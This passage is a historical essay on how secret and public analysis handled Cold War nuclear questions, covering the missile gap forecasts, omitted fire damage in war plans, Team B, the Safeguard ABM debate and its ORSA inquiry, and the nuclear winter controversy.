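The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. American officials urgently wanted to know how many ICBMs the Soviets would soon have. They got forecasts from National Intelligence Estimates, secret reports that the CIA prepared jointly with the State Department and the intelligence branches of the armed services.

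In November 1968 Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, reviewed forecasts of Soviet ICBM numbers for his superiors in a paper included in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). In December 1957 the estimators thought that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 they projected 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961 they put the actual number at 10 to 25, which was still somewhat high. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, two CIA analysts whose history Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, compared the February 1960 forecast with the numbers analysts later established.

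| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast of launchers, February 1960 | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high, although the estimators had many critics. According to Stoertz, the agencies shared their evidence, any member of the board that approved the estimates could record a dissent, and in 1958 and 1959 the CIA consulted 40 advisers on missiles from industry, universities and other parts of government. But the sharing was less complete in practice. Early in 1960 the Air Force briefed the board from its own list of suspected launch sites, and the committee responsible for evaluating such evidence had to demand a written copy.

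People used their right to dissent, and the estimate of August 1960 had thirty-six dissenting footnotes, but their views covered too narrow a range. For mid-1961 the Air Force expected about 200 missiles, the Army and Navy about 50, and the CIA something in between. All of these forecasts were badly wrong, and so was their average.

The lowest estimates were the most accurate, but few people took them seriously. The journalist Fred Kaplan gives some of the reasons in a chapter that Bird and Bird also reprint. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and stood to gain if the Soviet missile force was small. The head of naval intelligence had also refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. The other agencies heard the Army and Navy's dissent but discounted it because it came from them. This resembles Nguyen's echo chamber, although these dissenters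 had given their colleagues some grounds for distrust.

Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier mistake. In 1956 the agencies had predicted about 500 Soviet long-range bombers, partly because the Air Force assumed that a Moscow factory built them in batches of ten. CIA economists under Edward Proctor studied photographs of the tail numbers, found some ending in 0 to 4 but none ending in 5 to 9, and concluded that the factory built the bombers in batches of five. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. But if the factory had used all ten endings equally, the chance that even ten photographed tail numbers would all end in 0 to 4 is one in 1,024.

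The economists won, so classified debate could correct a data error. But in Kaplan's account, they won only after Sputnik, when everyone could still believe that Moscow wanted a force big enough to destroy America's and had simply switched from bombers to missiles. The Air Force kept the same number but applied it to missiles instead of bombers.

The error in the missile forecast also came mainly from poor data. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, dictated a briefing note in February 1961 that was not published at the time. He wrote that the agencies had fairly good evidence about the missile's performance because they could monitor its test flights. He called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal", and would have preferred to give no numbers. The analysts later concluded that in 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few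 of their first ICBM, a huge and awkward rocket, and to wait for a better one. The Soviets kept that decision secret, so American readers would not have known about it even if Washington had published every estimate in full.

Outsiders could still contribute, though. In August 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made America's Atlas missile, told the CIA's director that the Soviets were testing far more ICBMs than the CIA reported. He had heard this from Air Force sources. An intelligence committee looked for the missing tests, found none and kept the count at six. Lanphier objected that, in his company's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready, so six tests did not fit a forecast of 100 missiles within a year or two. He was right about the inconsistency, but he blamed the count rather than the forecast. His company, which sold missiles, also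 stood to benefit from a larger Soviet programme.

Over the following months the CIA's leaders reluctantly concluded that the error was in the forecast. A panel of outside missile experts helped them reach this conclusion in August 1959. It had expected 30 to 40 Soviet tests by then but found that there had been 25, so it advised that the Soviets were not running a crash programme. The February 1960 estimate reflected this judgement, and its figures for mid-1961 were less than half those forecast in 1957. Some of the fall came from estimating what the Soviets would probably build instead of what they could build, but criticism in secret had also removed part of the error.

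It might have removed more if the analysts had given more weight to how little they found. They checked about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. Stoertz records that they reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean a lack of deployment. This is correct, but an empty search can still be strong evidence. If the missiles stood at thirty randomly scattered sites and American cameras had covered a tenth of the likely ground, the chance of photographing none of the sites would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. With a single site it would be 90 per cent, or about twenty times higher. Real flights did not sample the country at random, so the true ratio was probably lower. Intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command argued that the Soviets hid missiles in barn silos and monasteries, a view that gave its believers no reason to change their minds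 when a photograph showed nothing.

New evidence ended the dispute over the Soviet ICBM force. In August 1960 a Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had produced. In spring 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told the CIA and the British that the ICBM force was practically non-existent, but his word alone did not settle the matter. By that summer, satellite coverage was good enough to show that the suspected sites were either not missile sites or barely under construction. The Air Force still dissented from the September estimate.

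American secrecy did prolong the error in one place, RAND. Kaplan reports that after 1958 the CIA stopped sending the estimates to contractors. RAND's analysts then got their figures from the Air Force and did not know that other agencies had lower ones. To be cautious, they tested their conclusions about bomber bases against attacks by only 150 or 250 missiles, but some agencies expected 50. This is good evidence that secrecy prolonged mistakes, though the CIA could have prevented this one by sending the footnotes to a few dozen people who already had clearances.

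The public knew parts of the conclusions but almost none of the evidence. Officials leaked the figures selectively, and Stoertz found that both defenders and critics of the Eisenhower administration used them. Leading Democratic senators had heard mainly the Air Force's numbers and knew nothing of the U-2. When the forecast fell in early 1960, Senator Lyndon Johnson's committees asked the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, why the "yardstick" had changed, as if an honest revision were suspicious.

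The public debate also contained an error. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* explains that people confused the missiles the Soviets could deploy with those they probably would. The United States always had at least as many ICBMs in service as the Soviet Union. People could have noticed the confusion without a security clearance, but years of open debate did not correct it.

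### Fire damage

The missile estimators were missing information, but the war planners had known since 1945 that nuclear bombs burn cities, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had both burned. Yet Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford University, found that for half a century the American government's damage predictions included blast but left out fire. In her book *Whole World on Fire* (2004), she argued that nuclear weapons could be two to five times as destructive as the plans assumed. A moderate difference in distance would be enough for this, because area grows with the square of the radius. Fires that reach 1.4 times as far as the blast destroy twice the area, and fires that reach 2.2 times as far destroy almost five times the area.

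Eden attributes this omission to organisational routine. An organisation chooses which problems to solve, hires people who can solve them and builds their methods into its procedures. The Air Force wanted to destroy particular military and industrial structures. Engineers who understood blast gave it steadily better tables of the damage blast would do, while fire damage still seemed too dependent on the weather to predict. *Response to My Critics* (Eden, 2006) describes a briefing on the war plan at which someone asked how many people the plan would kill. The officer replied that they were talking about "counter-military operations" and went on with his slides.

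The planners had a respectable reason to count blast damage and leave out fire, since a commander who must be certain of destroying a target may want to count only the effect he can rely on. But Eden sided with two physicists, Theodore Postol and Harold Brode, who argued that fire's range is about as predictable as that of blast. They also held that when larger weapons explode in or near cities, fire usually reaches further than blast, even in most rain, fog and snow. Eden found their physical reasoning simple and consistent with the historical data, though she admitted that the world might not behave as they thought.

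Peter Zimmerman (2005), reviewing Eden's *Whole World on Fire* in *Physics Today*, accused her of seeing a conspiracy where there was only ordinary government inertia. He wrote that planners had no reliable way to calculate mass fires before the 1980s, and that maps of Hiroshima show a much larger area destroyed by blast than by fire. He also criticised her for opening with a 100-kiloton bomb that explodes on the ground, which weakens the blast. Eden (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, replied that her example was a 300-kiloton bomb exploding 1,500 feet up, and that she had argued vigorously against any conspiracy explanation.

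Anyone with a copy of the book could settle both of those points, and the magazine printed her correction within three months. She and Zimmerman also agreed more than the tone of their exchange suggests, since both blamed inertia. Zimmerman's remark about the 1980s is a fair defence of the planners for the first thirty-odd years, but not for the period that followed. Brode and his colleagues, who worked on government contracts, developed a way to add fire to the existing damage calculations and persuaded a number of insiders, but in 1992 officials decided not to rethink fire damage in the war plan.

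Critics with the right expertise and access to the right people pointed out the omission, but the planners did not act on it. Secrecy cannot fully explain that, though it did keep other critics away. A physicist outside the government could be an expert on firestorms and not know that the planners ignored them, even in the 1980s, when scientists were publicly debating whether smoke from burning cities would cause a nuclear winter. If the planners' methods had been published, someone might well have raised the objection decades earlier. It is less clear that the planners would have listened, because Eden found no sign that they worried about the public learning how they did their calculations.

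### Team B

The third case is the closest the secret world came to organising the kind of opposition Mill wanted. By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders, believed that the National Intelligence Estimates understated Soviet progress in strategic weapons. It proposed a "competitive analysis", in which outside experts would study the same secret data and see whether it supported different conclusions. The CIA's director, William Colby, put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. There were three outside teams, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the team on Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard professor Richard Pipes.

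*Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), Team B's report, says the organisers chose experts "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The team had twelve weeks. Its main criticism was that the agencies' estimators relied on satellite photographs and other technical data, then interpreted the data by "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Because Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, the estimators inferred that the Soviet Union was building missiles only to deter an attack. Team B argued that Soviet doctrine, history and politics pointed to something more ambitious.

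This was a serious charge of omission, and it concerned a shared background assumption, the kind of thing Longino thought insiders find hardest to notice. Team B then went much further, concluding that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war and were seeking superiority in every branch of the military. It thought the danger might peak between about 1980 and 1983.

The Soviet build-up that Team B described was real. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the Soviet Union had by the mid-1970s caught up with an American force of about 2,200 ICBM warheads and was adding about 500 a year. The danger Team B inferred from it is more doubtful. Even if Soviet missiles could have destroyed American missiles in their silos, American submarines at sea could still have retaliated. The agencies were confident that the Soviets would not learn to hunt those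 submarines. Team B called that confidence "challengeable", but American missile submarines remained practically undetectable into the 1990s.

Team B also expected the Soviets to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. It argued that this was more than they needed for targets in Europe and Asia, which suggested a plan to bomb the United States. The Space Review puts total production at almost 500, so the forecast was slightly too high even if every aircraft was built by 1984, and less accurate if production continued after that. Team B's inference about the bomber's purpose looks worse than its forecast, because the same source says the aircraft were divided between medium-range bombing and attacks on ships.

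The central claim, about what Soviet leaders believed they could win, was never tested, because there was no war. A shortage of evidence may also explain why some parts of the exercise went much better than others. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1978), in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, found that the two technical teams had a real exchange with the agencies' analysts and contributed usefully. The discussions about Soviet objectives were more heated and settled less. The committee blamed the choice of members, which it said had predetermined the result, and noted that the agencies had sent fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents.

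Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan disagreed with his colleagues about the team's membership. He argued that it was reasonable to ask people who rejected a consensus why it had gone wrong, just as a similar exercise in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the missile gap. He had a point, since Mill also wanted objections to come from people who believed them. But a team chosen for its hawkish views would probably have reported a grave threat whatever the files contained, so readers had to judge its reasons and disregard its conclusion.

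Senator Malcolm Wallop complained instead that the committee had refused to say which side was right about the Soviet Union. He thought no one could judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. An adversarial collaboration would have made accuracy easier to judge. The two sides could have agreed in 1976 on what they would expect to see by 1984 if each was right, such as how many Backfires trained for missions against the United States. But they worked apart for most of the exercise, and neither said in advance what evidence it would accept.

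Somebody also leaked details of the review, and the press printed what the committee called a garbled and one-sided account. In February 1977 a CIA official drafting *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977) was still considering whether to discard the report or treat it as "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction". The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted extracts with an introduction that praises Team B for exposing faults that it says still affect American intelligence.

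### Errors in the other direction

Secret analysis both overstated and understated the Soviet threat. The missile gap and the boldest parts of Team B's report made the Soviet Union look more dangerous than it was. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter tested whether secret analysts tend to exaggerate threats, perhaps because their employers profit from alarm. He compared declassified American forecasts with the forces the Soviet Union later built and found that the forecasts made after the missile gap had been too low.

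Team B reported the same pattern from the classified files. In the mid-1960s the estimators wrote that they did not believe the Soviet Union aimed to match the United States in intercontinental missiles, and did not predict that it would overtake the American number of ICBM launchers until 1968. The agencies also found that they had underestimated the Soviet military budget for 1970 by half. Wohlstetter and Team B both wanted Washington to take the Soviet threat more seriously, which is a reason to check their choice of forecasts. But anyone, including people who dislike the result, can repeat a comparison between a dated forecast and a later count.

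The direction of error also depended on the weapon. American projections of Soviet air defences between 1972 and 1991 were mostly too high. The analysis was secret throughout, so secrecy does not explain why ICBM forecasts were too high before 1961 and too low for most of the following decade. A better explanation is that the analysts of each period shared an assumption about what Moscow wanted. In the 1950s they thought it wanted a large missile force as soon as possible, and in the 1960s they thought it would settle for a small one. The formula for correlated judges shows why forty advisers who share an assumption are little more reliable than a handful.

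### Which errors come to light

These cases are not a random sample. The missile gap became a scandal, Eden was looking for an explanation of a failure, and the Senate investigated Team B partly because of the leaks. Suppose secret analysts write 200 estimates and get 20 badly wrong. If historians write about 80 per cent of the failures and 5 per cent of the successes, readers will hear of 16 failures and 9 successes. They will think secret analysis fails 64 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

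The records are also biased in the opposite direction, because some errors in secret work were never exposed by satellite photographs or a war. Nobody knows how many there are, so nobody can calculate from the files how often classified analysis was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often than open debate. The files are more useful for learning how a particular mistake began and who objected to it. Even then, they do not show what would have happened if outsiders had seen the same evidence, so any claim about what openness would have changed is a judgement.

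The government also decides what historians may read. In the public copy of Stoertz's review, a deletion cuts off the sentence that explains why the agencies corrected their forecast in 1961. Readers learned more of the explanation from Parkinson and Potter's history, which the CIA approved for release in July 2011.

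## Public controversies over nuclear strategy, 1960 to 1986

Public controversies give some idea of how outside readers would have judged the secret evidence. Declassified files cannot show this. Between 1960 and 1986 Americans argued in print and before Congress about whether a country could survive a nuclear war, whether to build missile defences, and how the smoke from burning cities would affect the climate.

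### Herman Kahn and his critics

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, presented much of *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) in briefings and lectures before he published it. He argued that a nuclear war would be a disaster of limited size, that shelters and other preparations could make it smaller, and that a responsible government should therefore plan to survive one. One of his tables matched numbers of dead Americans with the years the economy would need to recover: one year for two million dead, ten for 20 million, and a hundred for 160 million. Both columns roughly double from one row to the next, so a careful reader could see that Kahn was illustrating a claim, not reporting a calculation. He openly listed seven optimistic assumptions that his hopes for recovery depended on, the last of which was that the effects he had neglected would prove unimportant.

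James Newman, who reviewed Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* for *Scientific American* in March 1961, called it "a moral tract on mass murder" and wondered whether its author really existed. He objected to planning for such a war at all and to comparing death tolls. New data could not have answered this objection, and Newman identified no particular error for Kahn to correct. Kahn replied that a war does not become less likely because decent people refuse to think about it. He offered the magazine an article in response, but the editor turned it down, so subscribers who read only the magazine did not see his defence. He made his case instead in another book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962).

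In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, argued that the strategists reasoned about what was best for one side when the danger came from both sides reasoning that way. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries can each arm or disarm. If both disarm, each gains 3, and if both arm, each gains 1. A country that arms alone gains 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country gains more by arming, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). An adviser to either government could therefore recommend arming without making an error in reasoning, but when both countries arm, each gains 1 instead of 3.

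Rapoport also doubted that anyone could assign meaningful probabilities to a kind of event that had never happened. Suppose, for example, that a shelter programme would cut the deaths in a war from 100 million to 50 million but might make leaders bolder in a crisis. The programme would reduce expected deaths only if it less than doubled the probability of war. Engineers can estimate how many people the shelters would save, but there is no record from which to estimate how much bolder leaders would become.

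The political scientist Philip Green made a related criticism, most fully in *Deadly Logic* (1966), that deterrence theorists presented political judgements as technical findings. In *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, he gave the example of America's decision to seek a clear ability to strike first, which relied on a belief that the Soviet Union could not match the effort. He called this "long-run irrationality" supported by short-run calculations, which he said left out the opponent's reaction. Later events supported him on that point, as the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missile launchers than the United States by the early 1970s.

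### Were the critics uninformed?

Wohlstetter gave the best-known version of the strategists' reply in "Scientists, Seers and Strategy" (*Foreign Affairs*, April 1963). His main targets were eminent scientists such as Blackett and C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a physicist. He argued that their authority in natural science did not extend to strategy, where good work required long and detailed study of costs, operations and politics as well as weapons. He thought scientists who made confident pronouncements about war without such study were acting as seers.

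Some evidence supported his argument. In December 1960 Snow told an American audience that some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years if the arms race continued. It did, but no nuclear weapon exploded in war or by accident in that time. Blackett's error about the size of hydrogen bombs also showed that a very able outsider could make a mistake because he lacked secret data.

Critics can be uninformed because they lack a clearance or because they have not done the reading. Wohlstetter complained mostly about the second, which anyone can remedy if the strategists publish. The criticisms of Kahn depended little on secret facts. Newman's moral objection required none, Rapoport's required only knowledge of how the strategists' arguments were structured, and Green's example concerned a policy that officials had discussed in public. A clearance would have helped someone check Kahn's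 casualty estimates, but not determine whether the survivors of a nuclear war would go back to work.

Wohlstetter answered Rapoport and others in "Sin and Games in America" (1964), saying that strategists made little practical use of game theory. The bomber-basing study supports him, since it compared distances, costs and losses. Rapoport could still reply that a strategist can reason for only one side even without writing down a game.

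As far as anyone can tell, these exchanges changed few minds on either side. Blackett had ended his critique of Wohlstetter's "delicate balance" with a warning, quoted in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (Doty, 1972). He feared that people would use the same arguments to prove the balance unstable again, even after weapons had improved. In 1969 Wohlstetter told the Senate that America's missiles were in danger.

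### The missile defence dispute reaches Congress

An antiballistic missile (ABM) intercepts and destroys incoming warheads. The armed services had wanted an ABM system since the 1950s, but scientists on the President's Science Advisory Committee confidentially advised against one, arguing that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any defence with multiple warheads and decoys. In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson met every past and present presidential science adviser and director of defence research. According to Doty, they all advised against a system to protect the country from a Soviet attack.

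In September Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, announced a lighter system called Sentinel, which he said would protect the country from China. He cited the scientists' opposition to a heavy system but did not mention that all but one of those he named also opposed the light one, as the physicists Primack and von Hippel point out in *Advising or Legitimizing?*.

Until then the dispute had been what Primack and von Hippel call a battle for the President's mind. It became public partly because the Army began acquiring land for missile sites near Boston, Chicago and other cities, which alarmed residents. Several advisers had also left the government and, now free to speak, took their case to Congress. In 1968 the Senate Armed Services Committee heard no witnesses against the administration's proposals. In March 1969 a subcommittee under Senator Albert Gore heard a series of opponents,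 including the physicist Hans Bethe and three men who had held the top scientific posts under President Eisenhower.

On 14 March President Richard Nixon announced that he would keep most of Sentinel's equipment, rename it Safeguard and use it mainly to protect the Minuteman missiles. These missiles stood in underground silos and made up most of America's intercontinental missile force. Nixon conceded that no available system could protect American cities from a full Soviet attack, as critics had said for years.

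Officials tried to answer the critics by citing other experts. David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, told the senators that he had discussed the Safeguard plan with Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who had chaired the advisory committee's panel on strategic weapons. Two days later Panofsky testified that they had met by chance at an airport and talked for about half an hour. He then explained at length why he thought the plan was unwise.

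John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, similarly claimed in 1970 that a panel containing many sceptics had reported that the equipment would "do the job". The senators could not check this because the report was confidential. But two members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to Gore that the panel had taken no such position. The Pentagon released the report a month after they testified. In it, the panel had written that a more cost-effective defence of Minuteman was possible.

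Packard and Foster were both asking the senators for deference. The experts they cited could correct them because the experts were free to speak and a congressional committee wanted to hear from them. If the whole exchange had been classified, the senators might still have learned the truth, but the officials would have had less reason to expect them to.

### Five per cent or twenty-five per cent

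The most famous technical disagreement in the debate was over how many of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet surprise attack in the mid-1970s. Wohlstetter estimated 5 per cent, while George Rathjens, a weapons analyst then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), estimated at least 25 per cent.

Both calculated the effect of an attack by the SS-9, a large Soviet missile. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), the administration thought the Soviet Union might have 420 of these by the mid-1970s, each with three five-megaton warheads that could hit separate targets, or 1,260 warheads in all. Some calculations assumed 500 missiles. The Federation, a scientists' lobby, opposed the ABM, so its newsletter is more reliable for the figures than for its verdicts.

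Rathjens used one-megaton warheads and assumed that silos were stronger than his critics believed. Wohlstetter used larger warheads and assumed that the Soviet Union could "reprogram" its missiles, meaning that its commanders could see which had failed and quickly send others to the same targets. He assumed they could replace 85 per cent of the failures.

A simplified calculation shows how much these choices matter. Suppose that a fifth of Soviet warheads fail to arrive, and that a warhead that arrives destroys its silo 95 per cent of the time. The attacker has 1,260 warheads and aims two at each of 260 silos and one at each of the other 740. A silo facing one warhead survives with probability 1 − (0.8 × 0.95) = 0.24, and a silo facing two survives with probability 0.24², or about 0.06. The expected number of survivors is (740 × 0.24) + (260 × 0.06), or about 193. Each other row of the table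 changes one of these assumptions.

| Warheads | Chance that an arriving warhead destroys its silo | Failures replaced | Minuteman missiles surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,260 | 95% | None | About 190 |
| 1,260 | 95% | 85% | About 80 |
| 1,260 | 80% | None | About 300 |
| 2,000 | 95% | None | About 60 |

These inputs are illustrative, not the exact ones that Wohlstetter and Rathjens used. They give results from 6 to 30 per cent with correct arithmetic. Doty wrote that the calculation needed only "high school mathematics" and that the two men would have got the same answer from the same assumptions, so checking the derivation could not have settled their dispute.

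Wohlstetter found real faults in some of the factual assumptions, and Rathjens later admitted one. Rathjens had accused Wohlstetter of assuming that the Soviet Union could replace every failed missile, when Wohlstetter had excluded 15 per cent of the failures. Wohlstetter's testimony was published, so he could correct this data error without classified information.

Other assumptions were guesses about Soviet engineering. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised the Pentagon for more than a decade, discussed reprogramming in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), a collection of letters about the dispute. He thought it was possible in principle but might require computing hundreds of trajectories within seconds. He argued that a Soviet planner would prefer to build enough warheads to aim two at every silo. That would take 2,000 warheads, or nearly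 670 SS-9s, well above the 420 forecast.

In the same collection, Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey defended Wohlstetter. They pointed out that early in the debate he had also done the calculation without assuming reprogramming. He had used the number of one-megaton warheads that an SS-9 could carry, according to intelligence estimates, and had obtained much the same answer. His opponents had never dealt with that calculation. This is the best argument on his side, because it shows that his conclusion did not depend on the assumption his critics attacked most.

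The critics cared more about whether Safeguard would work. Rathjens told the Senate in 1969 that Minuteman would become vulnerable in the 1970s, and that Safeguard would do very little to protect it. The system depended on a few large, expensive radars, which the Soviet Union could attack. Safeguard would be unnecessary against a small Soviet force and overwhelmed by a large one. Garwin thought the range of force sizes in between, where it would be useful, might be only about 10 per cent wide. If that range was 500 to 550 SS-9s, and the Soviet Union built 50 a year as the administration assumed, Safeguard would be useful for one year.

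Hoeber and McGarvey objected that the United States could enlarge Safeguard as the threat grew, so it was wrong to compare a fixed defence with a growing attack. The objection is partly fair, but Congress was deciding whether to fund the system as proposed. Panofsky and others had already proposed developing a cheaper defence with smaller radars.

The number of Minuteman missiles that would survive a Soviet attack depended on the accuracy, reliability and future size of the Soviet force, about which the public knew only what officials chose to release. The argument that Safeguard would be useful only in a narrow range of cases held for many possible values of those numbers, so people could assess it without knowing them. Primack and von Hippel concluded from the debate that the public can discuss what an advanced weapon can do without learning its classified details. This was largely true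 of Safeguard's adequacy, but much less true of the threat to Minuteman.

### A professional tribunal

The Senate approved Safeguard in August 1969 by 51 votes to 50, with the Vice President breaking the tie. On 8 November Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA), of which he was a member, to examine his opponents' professional conduct. Operations research is the mathematical study of practical decisions, and the society had about 8,000 members. He suggested that it concentrate on the vulnerability of Minuteman and said it need not consider the entire range of issues.

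A committee of six reported in 1971 that the critics' analyses were "often inappropriate, misleading, or factually in error", according to a newspaper column by Joseph Alsop reprinted in the Congressional Record's *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation* (1971). Wohlstetter had corrected Alsop's count of American bases in 1959. The committee said Rathjens had left out data that would have weakened his case. It praised Wohlstetter's calculations and found little wrong with them.

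Five members of the society's council (which had 12 members by Doty's count and 13 by the Federation's) opposed publication. In a signed dissent they argued that the society should not take on the "quasi-judicial" task of judging individuals' behaviour. They also pointed out that the committee lacked full access to the evidence, could not summon witnesses and had no rules set in advance, and they said it should have sent the report to referees.

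Rathjens had refused to take part in the inquiry, as had Steven Weinberg and Jerome Wiesner, two other MIT scientists the committee criticised. They answered in a 26-page statement, which The Harvard Crimson summarised in *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation*. They said that the committee had mistaken a political contest between the administration and the Senate for a technical one between experts. Many of their own calculations used wrong or incomplete figures from the administration. They denied that ORSA had the right to police non-members, or the resources to do it well. They also objected to committee member Howard Berger, who had once worked under Rathjens. The Federation added that Berger had been a Pentagon official responsible for strategic systems during the debate.

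The society's defenders had a reasonable argument about jurisdiction. Leslie Edie, its vice president, compared the inquiry to astronomers criticising Immanuel Velikovsky, who wrote popular books about planetary collisions and never claimed to be an astronomer. Another member, Paul Gottfried, said that nobody referees testimony to Congress, so someone ought to check it afterwards. The journal's editor said the report had received more review than an ordinary article. These arguments support publishing a critique of the testimony, but not presenting it as the verdict of a body to which only one side belonged.

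The inquiry's scope was a more serious problem, because the committee dealt almost entirely with the threat to Minuteman and hardly at all with whether Safeguard could meet it. Doty thought this left out most of what the critics had argued about. The committee conceded, in less than two pages near the end, that the administration seemed to have avoided the basic question of how easily an enemy could counter the defence. Douglas Brooks, a member who admired the society's new guidelines for analysts, accused the committee of choosing the wrong framework, which he called the cardinal sin of operations research.

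The committee also set unequal standards of proof. Supporters of the ABM had to describe one reasonable set of future circumstances in which it would be desirable, while opponents had to show that it would be undesirable in all of them. Garwin could make no sense of this. Car insurance is also desirable in some futures, but whether to buy it depends on the price and how likely those futures are. Under the committee's rule, Congress would have to approve almost any weapon.

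The verdict persuaded hardly anyone who already had a view. Doty found that, among the people he knew with detailed knowledge of the subject, all but one of the ABM supporters favoured the report and all the opponents criticised it. Donald Rumsfeld, then an adviser to Nixon, congratulated the society and predicted that experts would be more careful when they testified to Congress. Doty thought the inquiry harmful on the whole but allowed that it might lead some people to calculate more carefully. But experts who expected such an inquiry might decide not to testify.

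Events and later decisions did more to settle the substance of the dispute. In 1970 the Pentagon told Congress that the threat could turn out "considerably larger" than Safeguard could handle, and that the Pentagon would develop smaller and cheaper radars, as the critics had recommended. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Charges Administration Misrepresents Soviet Threat* (1972) argued from the administration's own figures that the danger was receding. According to the Federation, as of late 1971 nobody had confirmed a Soviet test of warheads that could truly hit separate targets. A treaty in May 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two ABM sites each. The Army finished only one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, and closed it in 1976 after a few months of full operation.

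Wohlstetter corrected some errors in the critics' data, but the critics were right that the administration had drawn the wrong conclusion about Safeguard. Wohlstetter correctly predicted that Minuteman would become more vulnerable, though the danger came later than he had assumed and from newer missiles than the SS-9, which never carried independently aimed warheads. Rathjens had also expected Minuteman to become more vulnerable, so they differed little on this point. Robert Machol, ORSA's president when it published the report, later judged in *The ORSA Guidelines Report* that the Senate debate, which took place before the tribunal met, had been beneficial because it was the first full public airing of the technical arguments.

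### Nuclear winter

Smoke was one of the effects that Kahn had assumed to be unimportant. The government had studied the effects of nuclear weapons since 1945, but its damage calculations left out fire, so its planners had little reason to ask where the smoke would go. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks published an article in the Swedish journal *Ambio* suggesting that smoke from a nuclear war could block much of the sunlight over the northern hemisphere.

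In December 1983, five American scientists, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, published "Nuclear Winter" in *Science*. The paper soon became known as TTAPS, after their initials. To calculate how smoke from a nuclear war would affect temperatures, they estimated how much material would burn, how much smoke would rise and how much sunlight it would absorb, then put the results into a model of a single column of air. In their main case, a war with 5,000 megatons of explosions, the average land temperature fell from about 13 °C to about −23 °C within weeks. They also found severe cooling after an attack on cities with only 100 megatons.

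The direct sunlight that gets through a layer of smoke falls exponentially as the amount of smoke increases. A layer with an absorption depth of 3 lets through a fraction e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. Half as much smoke lets through e⁻¹·⁵, or about 22 per cent. Researchers could easily be wrong by a factor of two about how cities burn, and an error of that size in the smoke would change the remaining sunlight by more than a factor of four.

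The model had no oceans, seasons or winds, and the five scientists wrote that heat from the oceans would reduce the cooling by roughly 30 per cent in the middle of continents and 70 per cent near coasts. This correction reduced the fall of 36 degrees to about 25 degrees inland and 11 on the coast, but the uncorrected figure became famous. Sagan had announced the results in *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers, nearly two months before the paper appeared, though about a hundred scientists had examined them at a meeting that April.

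Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider worked at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, a civilian institute with a three-dimensional model of the world's atmosphere. With Curt Covey, they published their first results in *Nature* in 1984. In their model, oceans warmed the land, smoke spread unevenly and, in later versions, rain washed some of it out. Thompson and Schneider reported in "Nuclear Winter Reappraised" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1986) that a July war would cool northern mid-latitude land by roughly 10 to 15 degrees on average. They thought human extinction from the cold was now extremely unlikely, but that failed harvests could still kill very large numbers of people. Others called their result "nuclear autumn".

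The nuclear winter debate is a good example of open criticism reducing an error. Thompson and Schneider agreed with Sagan that smoke could matter, shared his concern about nuclear war and had an independent model, so they were hard to dismiss as apologists for the Pentagon. The five TTAPS scientists also took up some of the criticism. In 1990 they published a new assessment with smaller average temperature falls than in 1983, though they still expected severe effects.

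Estimates of the severity had fallen, but a 2007 study by Alan Robock and colleagues described a worse and much longer disaster than Thompson and Schneider expected. It used a modern climate model to simulate a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the model, sunlight heated the soot and lifted it higher, where rain could not remove it. The world cooled by 7 to 8 degrees on average and was still about 4 degrees colder after ten years. These figures include the oceans and cover whole years, so they are not directly comparable with those for a July week on land.

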